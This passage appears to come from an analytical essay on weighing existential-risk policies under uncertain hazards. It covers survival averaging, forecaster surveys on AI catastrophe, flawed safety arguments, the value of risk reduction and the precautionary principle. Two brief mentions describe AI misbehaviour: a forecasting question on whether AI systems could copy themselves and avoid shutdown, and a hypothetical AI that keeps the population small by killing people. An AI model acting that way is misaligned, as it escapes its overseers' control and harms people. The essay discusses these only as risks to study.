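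## Comparing policies when the risk estimates are uncertain

In the geoengineering example, the chance of nuclear war could be anywhere between 0.1 and 1 percent a year. Over a long horizon, calculating survival from the average rate makes humanity's prospects look much worse than the estimates imply, and it can make the wrong policy look best.

### Averaging survival instead of the hazard

Suppose a government thinks the yearly hazard under Policy D is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent, and will stay the same for 200 years. Humanity's chance of surviving that long is 82 percent at the lower hazard and 2 percent at the higher one, for an average of 42 percent. Calculating survival from the average hazard of 1 percent a year gives only 13.5 percent.

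The answers differ because survival does not fall in proportion to the hazard. Raising the hazard from 1 to 1.9 percent lowers the 200-year survival probability by 11 percentage points, while cutting it from 1 to 0.1 percent raises that probability by 68 points. The correct method is to calculate survival for each possible hazard and then average the results.

This matters only if the same unknown hazard applies every year. If a coin toss decided each year whether the hazard was 0.1 or 1.9 percent, the chance of surviving 200 years would be 13.6 percent, almost the same as with the average hazard. Using the average hazard is also accurate enough when the cumulative hazard is no more than a few percent.

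Suppose Policy E holds the hazard at exactly 0.5 percent a year. That is half of D's average hazard, so anyone who compares average hazards will always prefer E.

| Horizon | Survival under E | Survival under D | D's survival if calculated from its average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 78% | 67% | 61% |
| 100 years | 61% | 53% | 37% |
| 200 years | 37% | 42% | 13.5% |

D overtakes E after about 160 years. Under D, humanity has little chance of surviving that long if the hazard is the high one, but a good chance if it is the low one.

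Using the average hazard also makes desperate gambles look too attractive. Suppose a government following D could take a one-time gamble that, if it succeeded, would remove the hazard for the next 200 years. The average hazard implies that the gamble is worth taking at any risk up to 86 percent. The correct limit is 58 percent, because there is an even chance that the hazard being removed is only 0.1 percent a year.

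### Learning from survival

Each year that humanity survives under D makes the low hazard more likely to be the true one. Out of 1,000 histories with the low hazard, about 905 last a century, compared with about 150 out of 1,000 with the high hazard. Someone alive after 100 years should therefore put the chance of the low hazard at 905 out of 1,055, or 86 percent. By then, the expected hazard has fallen from 1 to 0.36 percent a year, although the true hazard has not changed.

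Downey's *Hazard and Survival* describes a medical case with the same structure. A patient's disease is equally likely to have either of two rates of progression. After four years without progression, the probability that the slower rate applies has risen from 50 to 52 percent, and the expected hazard has fallen from 2 to 1.96 percent.

*Survivorship curves and existential risk* explains that a constant hazard appears as a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic survival scale. D's curve starts steep and then flattens as the high-hazard histories drop out. Life expectancy is the area under an ordinary survival curve. It is 526 years for D, compared with 100 years at a known hazard of 1 percent.

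It is less clear how much humanity's survival so far should reassure people today. With a single threat, Gerig and colleagues start from a 50 percent chance that our civilisation will last. They then adjust for the fact that we live early, before our civilisation has become long-lived. If a long-lived civilisation contains a million times as many people as a short-lived one, nearly everyone in a universe with many long-lived civilisations would live later than we do. Living this early is evidence that such civilisations are rare, and the chance that ours will last drops to about 7 percent.

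The argument assumes we can treat ourselves as a random sample of everyone who exists. If we are instead a sample of everyone who might have existed, the effect disappears. Gerig and his co-authors disagree among themselves about which assumption is right. The dispute affects how likely each hazard seems at the start, but we must still average survival over the possible hazards in the same way.

### How far forecasters disagree

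Real estimates can differ far more than D's two hazards. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

Clancy's pandemic figures come from a tournament held to find out whether informed people could agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presented the results in 2023. From June to October 2022, experts on various risks and superforecasters made predictions and tried to persuade one another, with money as an incentive, but few changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent.

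The experts were not a neutral sample. About 42 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays much attention to existential risk. About half of the experts also dropped out. The wording of a question can affect estimates too. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages.

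When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Accuracy on the 38 questions did not correlate with forecasters' estimates of long-term risk, so it doesn't yet show whose extinction forecasts deserve more trust.

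The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel. In May and June 2026, the panel's experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). In September, the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced similar forecasts by four leading AI models.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
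|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. Extinction is only one of the outcomes that would count as such a catastrophe, so its probability should be lower.

The experts broadly agreed that rapid progress adds risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe occurred.

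In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied why people disagree about the risk from AI. In 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

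Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought that killing every human would be hard even for advanced AI. The worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Their estimates were much closer over a longer period. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance of severe harm from AI, including large falls in population or well-being, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent.

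*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its authors reposted in October 2026, concludes that governments should not rely on such numbers. It argues that no validated method produces them, and that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good objection to basing a burdensome policy on one person's figure of 10 percent, but a government that ignores the estimates still has to choose a policy.

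### When the calculation may be wrong

A very low estimate can be as doubtful as a high one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

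where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the second term alone is one in a million. The full probability is therefore about 1,000 times the report's figure.

A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also examine an analysis behind the safety report for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York, which put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

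Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for survivorship bias. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. An error in a safety argument is therefore a reason to have less confidence in the original figure, but it doesn't show that the danger is real.

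*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case. A physicist suggested in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, was below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be anywhere near that sure of an argument.

The same reasoning applies to Fouchier's claim that his laboratory would cause one pandemic every 33 billion years. If there is even a 1 percent chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate is right instead, the risk is at least one in a million per year, about 33,000 times his figure.

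### Errors on both sides of the comparison

The possibility of error doesn't always count against action. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is harmless. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil is no more likely to end the world than not dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel out. Allowing for error also lowers very high risk estimates. If an argument puts the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent, the chance that the argument is flawed makes survival more likely than 1 percent.

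When a policy adds risk now to reduce it later, the estimate of the later benefit usually needs the larger correction. Suppose a research programme has a calculated immediate risk of 0.01 percent and is expected to reduce later risk by 0.5 percentage points. If there is a 1 percent chance that the risk calculation is flawed, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it is, the immediate risk rises to 0.11 percent.

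The programme provides its benefit only if the research succeeds, someone turns it into a working safeguard, and governments use it. The expected danger must also appear, and no safer project can have already provided the same protection. If each of these five conditions has an 80 percent chance of being met, given the ones before it, the chance of meeting all five is only 33 percent. The expected benefit is then 0.16 points. The programme still lowers total risk, but by about 0.05 points instead of 0.49.

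The immediate risk of a policy is sometimes harder to estimate than the risk it is meant to reduce. People disagree far more about the danger of launching superintelligence than about the danger from asteroids, so most of the uncertainty in a plan to use superintelligence against asteroids would come from the launch.

### Finding out which assumptions matter

A government can often compare policies without knowing the exact risks. It can calculate the value of an uncertain quantity at which the decision would change, and then ask whether that value is plausible. In the research example, the programme raises humanity's chance of survival if it has more than a 22 percent chance of delivering its promised benefit. Without the correction to the immediate risk, that threshold would have appeared to be 2 percent.

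Ord and his co-authors do a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. For the experiment to be acceptable, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must then be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had given a good reason to assume it was that low.

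When several quantities are uncertain, it helps to try the extremes together. The table shows the approximate change in humanity's chance of survival, in percentage points, for a policy whose immediate risk and later benefit are each uncertain by a factor of ten:

| | Reduces later risk by 0.2 points | Reduces later risk by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate risk of 0.1% | +0.1 | +1.9 |
| Immediate risk of 1% | −0.8 | +1.0 |

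The policy helps in three of the four cases, and fails only if its immediate risk is high and the danger it prevents is small. The forecasting tournament gives some reason to doubt that the four cases are equally likely, because participants who gave high estimates for one kind of risk tended to give high estimates for the others. If the same is true here, a pessimist would choose 1 percent for the immediate risk and 2 points for the danger prevented, and an optimist would choose 0.1 percent and 0.2 points. Both would support the policy, even though their estimates differ tenfold.

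Independent checks can reduce the uncertainty. In the one-in-a-billion example, suppose a second team reaches the same figure by an independent argument that also has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that both arguments are flawed is then one in a million, and the full risk drops from about one in a million to about two in a billion. Real arguments often share data and assumptions, so the improvement is usually smaller. Ord and his co-authors also recommend having one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real.

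Conditional forecasts, which estimate the risk under each policy, would be especially useful but are harder to get right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead readers about a policy's effect. For example, governments might halt a line of research because an accident had revealed its dangers. Forecasters would therefore expect more risk in worlds with a halt, even if the halt itself reduced risk. For the same reason, the gap between the experts' forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress doesn't measure how much a law that slowed AI would help.

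### Waiting for evidence

If a decision can wait, a government can use the time to learn which risk estimate is right. Suppose a new technology has a launch risk of either 2 or 20 percent, both equally likely, and would remove all other dangers if it succeeded. Without it, humanity faces a total risk of 10 percent. Launching now gives an 89 percent chance of survival, compared with 90 percent for never launching.

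Suppose a test would reveal the true launch risk, and that one percentage point of the 10 percent background risk falls during the test. If the launch risk turns out to be 2 percent, the government launches, and humanity's chance of survival is 97 percent. If it is 20 percent, the government doesn't launch, and the chance is 90 percent. Testing first therefore gives an average survival chance of 93.5 percent, better than either decision made today.

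The advantage depends on the test's accuracy. If the test is right 80 percent of the time, the average is 91.7 percent. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, it is worthless, because not launching would be slightly safer even after a good result.

Forecasters normally learn by setting a deadline and waiting to see who was right. Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that this isn't a satisfactory way to check a prediction that everyone will die. He suggests that we might learn something about larger risks from smaller losses, and Ord and his co-authors make a similar recommendation. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such events became much more or less common than a risk model predicted, there would be reason to revise the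 model. But a lack of small disasters would provide little evidence about a danger that could arrive without warning.

Waiting for everyone to agree would probably take too long. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their two groups which questions that could be answered by 2030 would change their minds most. One of the top questions was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. But the answer to one of the top questions was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. A change that small could still alter the decision of a government close to its break-even point.

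Introducing a policy in stages is most useful when the early stages are reversible. Governments could stop a small geoengineering programme while the cooling was below 0.4°C, and they could resume research after a pause if its expected benefits looked more certain. They could not take back an escaped virus or a published method for making it more transmissible, so any tests would have to come before the experiment or its publication.

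## Survival and the value of what survives

The total-survival rule ranks policies only by humanity's chance of survival. Even a government with perfect forecasts would have to decide how much an increase in that chance is worth, because achieving it might mean giving up income or medical progress, and the future it protected might be short or unpleasant.

### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad builds on a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk, r. The expected value of the future is then

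W = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Suppose a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and changes nothing afterwards. It saves humanity in a fraction f × r of all possible histories. In each of those, humanity gains this century's value and everything it can expect later, v + W, which equals v ÷ r. The policy is therefore worth

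f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one century. The value also doesn't depend on the level of risk, so halving a 20 percent risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2 percent risk. In a dangerous world the policy is more likely to save humanity, but the survivors face the same danger in the next century.

If one measures the reduction in percentage points, pessimism weakens the case for acting. Removing one point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 percent and 0.5v when it is 2 percent. The contrast is sharper if the future keeps improving. Thorstad considers a case where the value of each century grows with the square of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries if the risk is 20 percent, but 49,950 centuries if it is 0.2 percent.

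These results count against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than anything else, but there are still plenty of ordinary reasons to reduce it. In the simple model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as ten years of everything humanity now values.

### Cumulative risk and background risk

Much larger figures are common. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, which comes to more than 10¹⁶ lives. He calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives.

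Thorstad (2023), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, objects that the reduction is larger than it sounds, because it applies to the total risk over 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, a constant risk could be no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). Starting from 20 percent, that would require cutting the risk in every century by a factor of more than 100,000.

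Dan Keys, a commenter on the post, replied that the difficulty comes from assuming a constant risk. Suppose humanity has a 1 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years, and after that a 0.01 percent chance of surviving the rest of the billion years. Raising the first chance from 1 to 1.01 percent is enough to achieve Bostrom's reduction. Thorstad agreed that Bostrom meant a further reduction in the total risk, whatever its current level, and that calculating it this way would be more general. Thorstad's warning still applies to anyone who quotes a cumulative figure without saying how the risk is spread over time.

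Thorstad also complains that such estimates ignore background risk. Suppose a policy prevents a 1 percent chance of extinction today. If humanity still faces a 20 percent risk per century from other causes, the policy saves 1 percent of an expected four centuries, or four years. If the other risks come to 0.1 percent per century, it saves about 1,000 years.

Background risk doesn't affect the break-even test, which determines only whether a gamble raises the probability of survival. But a government must account for background risk when deciding how much to pay for that gain.

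### If the danger ends

The simple model gives small values because the danger never stops. Thorstad also works out what happens if it does. Let the risk be r for N centuries, after which humanity reaches a safer future worth V. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and can't exceed v. The second is the increased chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. The table applies the formula to a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, starting from 20 percent. The values are in centuries like the present one:

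| Length of the dangerous stage | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 centuries | 1.3 | 12.8 | 128 |
| 20 centuries | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The danger must end soon, and the risk must then fall very low. If either condition fails, the value is close to the simple model's 0.1.

Thorstad doubts that both will hold. According to *Summary* (Harris, 2023), which condenses a later version of his paper, he considers whether humanity might become wise enough to control its power. Greater coordination might not be enough, since some single countries already contain 15 percent of the world's population, and no government is likely to be much more patient than its voters. Settling other planets would help against some dangers but probably not against engineered diseases or misaligned AI.

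In the comments on that summary, Larks complained that Thorstad had confined what seemed to be the main argument to a footnote. Many people expect the danger to end because advanced AI, if it goes well, would manage the other risks. The blogger titotal thought it reasonable to leave out such a large and unproven claim, but came to agree that it deserved more than a footnote. He also pointed out that an AI that permanently halved a 20 percent risk would only raise the value of the future from 4v to 9v.

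Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what could cause a 10 percent risk in every century for ever. He argued that a civilisation that had already discovered every important technology would face no new inventions and could build defences against all the known dangers. He gave perhaps a 20 percent chance that some permanent threat would be impossible or too expensive to defend against. This is a good argument that risk will eventually fall, but it is less helpful for estimating when. The table shows how much depends on whether risk falls after three centuries or fifty.

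A related reply is that risk may come from transitions, in which case counting centuries is misleading. Suppose humanity must make three dangerous transitions, each with a 20 percent risk, and is then safe. Cutting the first risk from 20 to 18 percent raises the chance of surviving all three from 51.2 to 52.5 percent. This holds whether the transitions take three centuries or thirty, provided the time between them is safe. But if a new transition arrives every century without end, the simple model applies again. People disagree about which case fits AI. Gerald Monroe, a software engineer who took part in the discussion, expected the danger to recur for as long as AI systems were much more intelligent than people.

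Someone who is unsure about all of this can still value risk reduction highly. If the best case in the table, worth 128 centuries, has a 5 percent chance, and permanent danger, worth 0.1, has a 95 percent chance, the average is 6.5 centuries, 65 times the value in the simple model. Joe Benton made a similar argument in reply to Thorstad. He divided his estimate of the benefit by 20 to allow for doubts about his own model, and thought Bostrom's main point survived. In his reply to Keys, however, Thorstad warned that "assignments of probability are not arguments" and need support. The warning matters here because the average depends almost entirely on the 5 percent. At 0.05 percent, it falls to 0.16 centuries.

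### How long a reduction lasts

Lasting effects matter especially for a policy that adds risk at the start. Suppose a policy in the simple model raises this century's risk from 20 to 30 percent, then lowers it to 10 percent. If the lower risk lasts one century, the expected value of the future falls from 4v to 3.85v. If it lasts two, the value rises to 4.17v, and if it lasts forever, to 7v.

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the model to cover reductions that last anywhere from one year to 2,000. The table shows his results for an action that removes one ten-thousandth of the existing risk, if every year has the same value. They are converted here into days of life for the whole world at its present quality:

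| How long the reduction lasts | Constant risk | One dangerous period | Two dangerous periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.04 days | 0.6 days | 0.5 days |
| 5 years | 0.2 days | 3.2 days | 2.7 days |
| 50 years | 1.7 days | 32 days | 26 days |
| 500 years | 11 days | 76 days | 62 days |
| 2,000 years | 16 days | 114 days | 139 days |

Each extra year of protection is worth less than the one before, because humanity is less likely to be alive to benefit from it. A second dangerous period lowers the value of a short reduction in risk by just under a fifth, since humanity may survive the first period and die in the second, but it raises the value of a 2,000-year reduction, which protects people in both periods.

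Muñoz Morán suspects that few reductions in risk last more than 50 years, because governments repeal laws, technology changes, and someone else might have taken the same action a few years later anyway. He has no data on how long real policies last. His suspicion is plausible for a limit on computing power that the next government may overturn, but less so for a shield against asteroids. His results also depend heavily on how the value of the future grows. If it grows with the cube of time, as in some models of space settlement, a reduction during a single dangerous period is worth about six million times as much as it would be if value stayed constant.

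### When the risk comes

The timing of a risk doesn't affect humanity's chance of surviving to the horizon, but it does affect how many years people live before then. In the original three-period example, Policy B gives the highest chance of surviving all three periods. But humanity completes an average of 2.86 periods under B, compared with 2.88 under both the baseline and Policy C, because a catastrophe under B tends to come early.

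If all three paths become safe after the third period, B overtakes the baseline on this measure after six more periods. But if each period is a decade and the future is discounted at more than about 1.3 percent a year, the baseline is better than B, even if the safe future never ends.

The effect is easier to calculate for a one-time gamble. Suppose a gamble with risk q would permanently remove a hazard of h a year, and every year of human life has the same value before discounting at a rate ρ. A safe future is worth 1/ρ years, and a future with the hazard is worth 1/(ρ + h). The gamble is worth taking if (1 − q)/ρ is larger than 1/(ρ + h), which means that

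q < h ÷ (ρ + h)

| Discount rate per year | Largest acceptable gamble to remove a hazard of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any risk below 100% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 3% | 3.2% |

Without discounting, the formula accepts a gamble with a 99 percent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 percent chance of lasting for ever, as does the total-survival rule with an unlimited horizon. Even a low discount rate prevents this. So does a constant hazard that the gamble can't remove, because it makes survival into distant years less likely. Growiec and Prettner point out that one can simply add such a hazard to the discount rate.

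Over a limited horizon, survival probability and expected lifespan can also rank policies differently. Suppose a gamble carries a 50 percent risk of immediate extinction but otherwise removes a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Over 1,000 years, it raises humanity's chance of survival from 37 to 50 percent but shortens the average time humanity survives within that period from 632 to 500 years. The gamble improves the chance of survival over any horizon longer than 693 years, but increases expected lifespan only over horizons longer than about 1,590 years.

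If the time horizon is unlimited, any chance of surviving forever makes the expected lifespan infinite. But Growiec and Prettner note that the expected lifespan can also be infinite when eventual extinction is certain, as happens if the probability of surviving to time t falls in proportion to 1/t.

### Growth against extinction

Most people would also accept some risk for a much better life, which the total-survival rule doesn't allow. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when a society should continue or stop rapid AI progress that could bring great wealth or human extinction.

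Suppose AI raises consumption by 8 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. A planner can stop using it at any time, which ends the risk and keeps the wealth. If a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption today, 8 percent growth raises the value of life by 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6 percent, in the first year. This exceeds the 1 percent risk, so the planner starts using AI. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the planner would never start.

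When to stop depends on γ, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value. Counting only the life people lead after the planner stops, the best choices are:

| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 20 times today's | 69% |
| 2 | 5 | 1.5 times today's | 95% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.2 times today's | 97% |

Growiec and Prettner quote Jones's explanation that, with γ above 1, "consumption gains have sharply diminishing returns and life becomes increasingly valuable". Richer people therefore lose more if they die and benefit less from becoming even richer.

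Growiec and Prettner compare a world without transformative AI, growing at 1.75 percent a year, with one in which AI takes over the main decisions and growth accelerates. The table gives their results for 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate. It shows the largest immediate risk of extinction that a planner should accept, and separately the earliest acceptable date if extinction is certain to follow:

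| γ | Largest immediate risk | Earliest date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any below 100% | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

The drop between γ = 1 and γ = 1.5 is large because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1. People today are close enough to that limit that even enormous wealth adds little utility. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which is in line with most estimates of how people treat risks to their own consumption.

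A more patient planner may take a larger gamble now but will insist on much more safety later. With a γ of 1, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the acceptable immediate risk from 34 to 88 percent, because the planner cares more about the long prosperous future. The lower rate also moves the earliest acceptable extinction from 30 to 267 years away.

It is doubtful whether such decisions should depend on γ. Growiec and Prettner call its use for extinction uncharted territory. People may tolerate a risk to their own lives more readily than a risk to humanity, because their children can outlive them. The decision may also fall to a few political leaders or company heads who are unusually willing to take risks.

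These calculations also omit any danger that AI would remove. Growiec and Prettner accept that AI might reduce other extinction risks, for example by designing vaccines, but think the risk it adds is several orders of magnitude larger. If they are right, the total-survival rule rejects the gamble at any value of γ, however rich the survivors would be.

### How much to spend on safety

Preventing a risk usually costs money without adding another risk, and concern for the present generation alone can justify a surprising amount of this spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent from Covid-19. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person,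 more than a year's output per head.

Jones finds that if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of output a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1 percent is worthwhile even without counting future generations. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is, but that it is far above current spending.

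Growiec and Prettner reach more extreme figures. With a γ of 1, a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. At that rate of growth, consumption would recover its earlier level in about seven years, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But the amount their planner would pay to remove the whole risk doesn't show how much risk the available research can remove.

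The methods that governments already use for road safety could justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply standard American cost-benefit analysis to their $400 billion programme, which includes vaccines, disease monitoring, arms control and AI safety research. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Lowering the probability of such an event by 0.1 percentage points would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, and discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, that is worth $646 billion. About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

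The 0.1-percentage-point reduction is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious valuation, the programme would still pay for itself if it reduced the risk by only 0.062 points, about a thirtieth of the risk they estimate for the decade.

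They also argue that a government following cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put future generations above everything else. The best measures for protecting people now are often the best for preventing extinction, and further measures achieve less once those are in place. For example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered disease spreads and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys humanity's future, for a total risk of 1 percent. Halving either chance reduces the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but then halving the other reduces it by only another 0.25.

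Refuges where a few people could survive and rebuild could matter greatly for humanity's survival, but they would save too few lives to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would justify funding them by counting what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually.

Their argument is strongest for measures that cut risk soon. At a discount rate of 3 percent, preventing a death a century from now counts about one nineteenth as much as preventing one today, and at 7 percent, less than one eight-hundredth as much. Cost-benefit analysis at these rates would therefore reject many policies that add risk now but make later centuries safer, even if they clearly raised humanity's total chance of survival.

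### Making the surviving future better

The value of survival also depends on what life is like afterwards. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 percent of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today.

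*Beyond Existential Risk* makes this point against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome. If humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival, and a surviving future would on average achieve a quarter of its potential, the expected value is 20 percent of that potential. Raising the chance of survival by 10 percentage points increases the expected value to 22.5 percent, while raising the average achievement by 10 points instead increases it to 28 percent. The better choice also depends on which improvement is easier to achieve. Muñoz Morán leaves policies that improve the future's quality for separate analysis.

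A policy can also make survival more likely but life worse. Suppose strict worldwide surveillance raised the chance of survival from 80 to 88 percent but made life 10 percent worse for as long as humanity lasted. The expected value would fall slightly, from 0.8 to 0.792 (0.88 × 0.9). The total-survival rule would still favour the surveillance, because a 10 percent loss of quality is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

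People can agree more easily on what would end the future than on what would make it better. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI told to maximise total welfare might create a vast population whose lives were barely worth living, while one told to maximise average welfare might keep the population small, even by killing people. A society that survives can still reconsider such goals unless its values have become fixed, so there is some reason to put survival first while people disagree.

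## The case for refusing added risk

Even a government that puts survival first may doubt that it has the right to endanger people today to protect people later. Under the added-risk rule, it has no such right. Several legal, moral and practical arguments support the rule, though some of them turn out to favour a different kind of caution.

### The precautionary principle

The most similar legal principle to the added-risk rule is the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible harm before scientists have proved it exists. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) accepts weak versions of this principle but rejects strong ones.

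Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development. They agreed that when damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This fits the total-survival rule, which uses probabilities and doesn't require proof. Under both, uncertainty doesn't justify ignoring the danger of an experiment or putting off research that might prevent a future pandemic.

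The strong version of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof. In 1998, scientists, officials, lawyers and activists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, declared that the proponents of an activity that threatens health or the environment should bear that burden. Some environmentalists would go further and stop any activity that might do significant damage until scientific evidence shows that it won't.

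Sunstein argues that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. Applied consistently, it would rule out all three options in the three-period example. Policy B expands research that nobody can prove safe. Policy C leaves people without protection against later dangers, and nobody can prove that safe either. The baseline carries a 2 percent risk in every period.

The added-risk rule avoids this paralysis because it always allows the baseline, but this makes its verdict depend on what people expected. Suppose the government has already funded the research, so that Policy B is the expected path. Cancelling the research would lower the risk in the first period but raise it in the second and third, so the rule forbids cancelling it. If the government hasn't yet funded the research, the rule forbids starting it, even though the risks are the same in both cases. A rule that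 forbids opposite options in the same choice can't be a basic principle, although it might still be useful in practice.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle appeals to people largely because they dislike a loss much more than they like an equal gain. Most people would also rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's average loss is slightly smaller. This caution makes sense when the choice is between a modest, certain loss and a risk of catastrophe. But when every option carries some chance of extinction, people who most dread extinction should prefer the option with the smallest total chance of it.

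### When precaution creates other risks

Risk-risk analysis compares the danger that a measure reduces with the dangers it creates. Sunstein uses it against the strong precautionary principle and cites *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a collection edited by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener. Precaution can take away a benefit. Longer testing of new medicines protects patients from harmful drugs, but other patients may die waiting for good ones. Precaution can also lead people to switch to something just as dangerous. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the planet.

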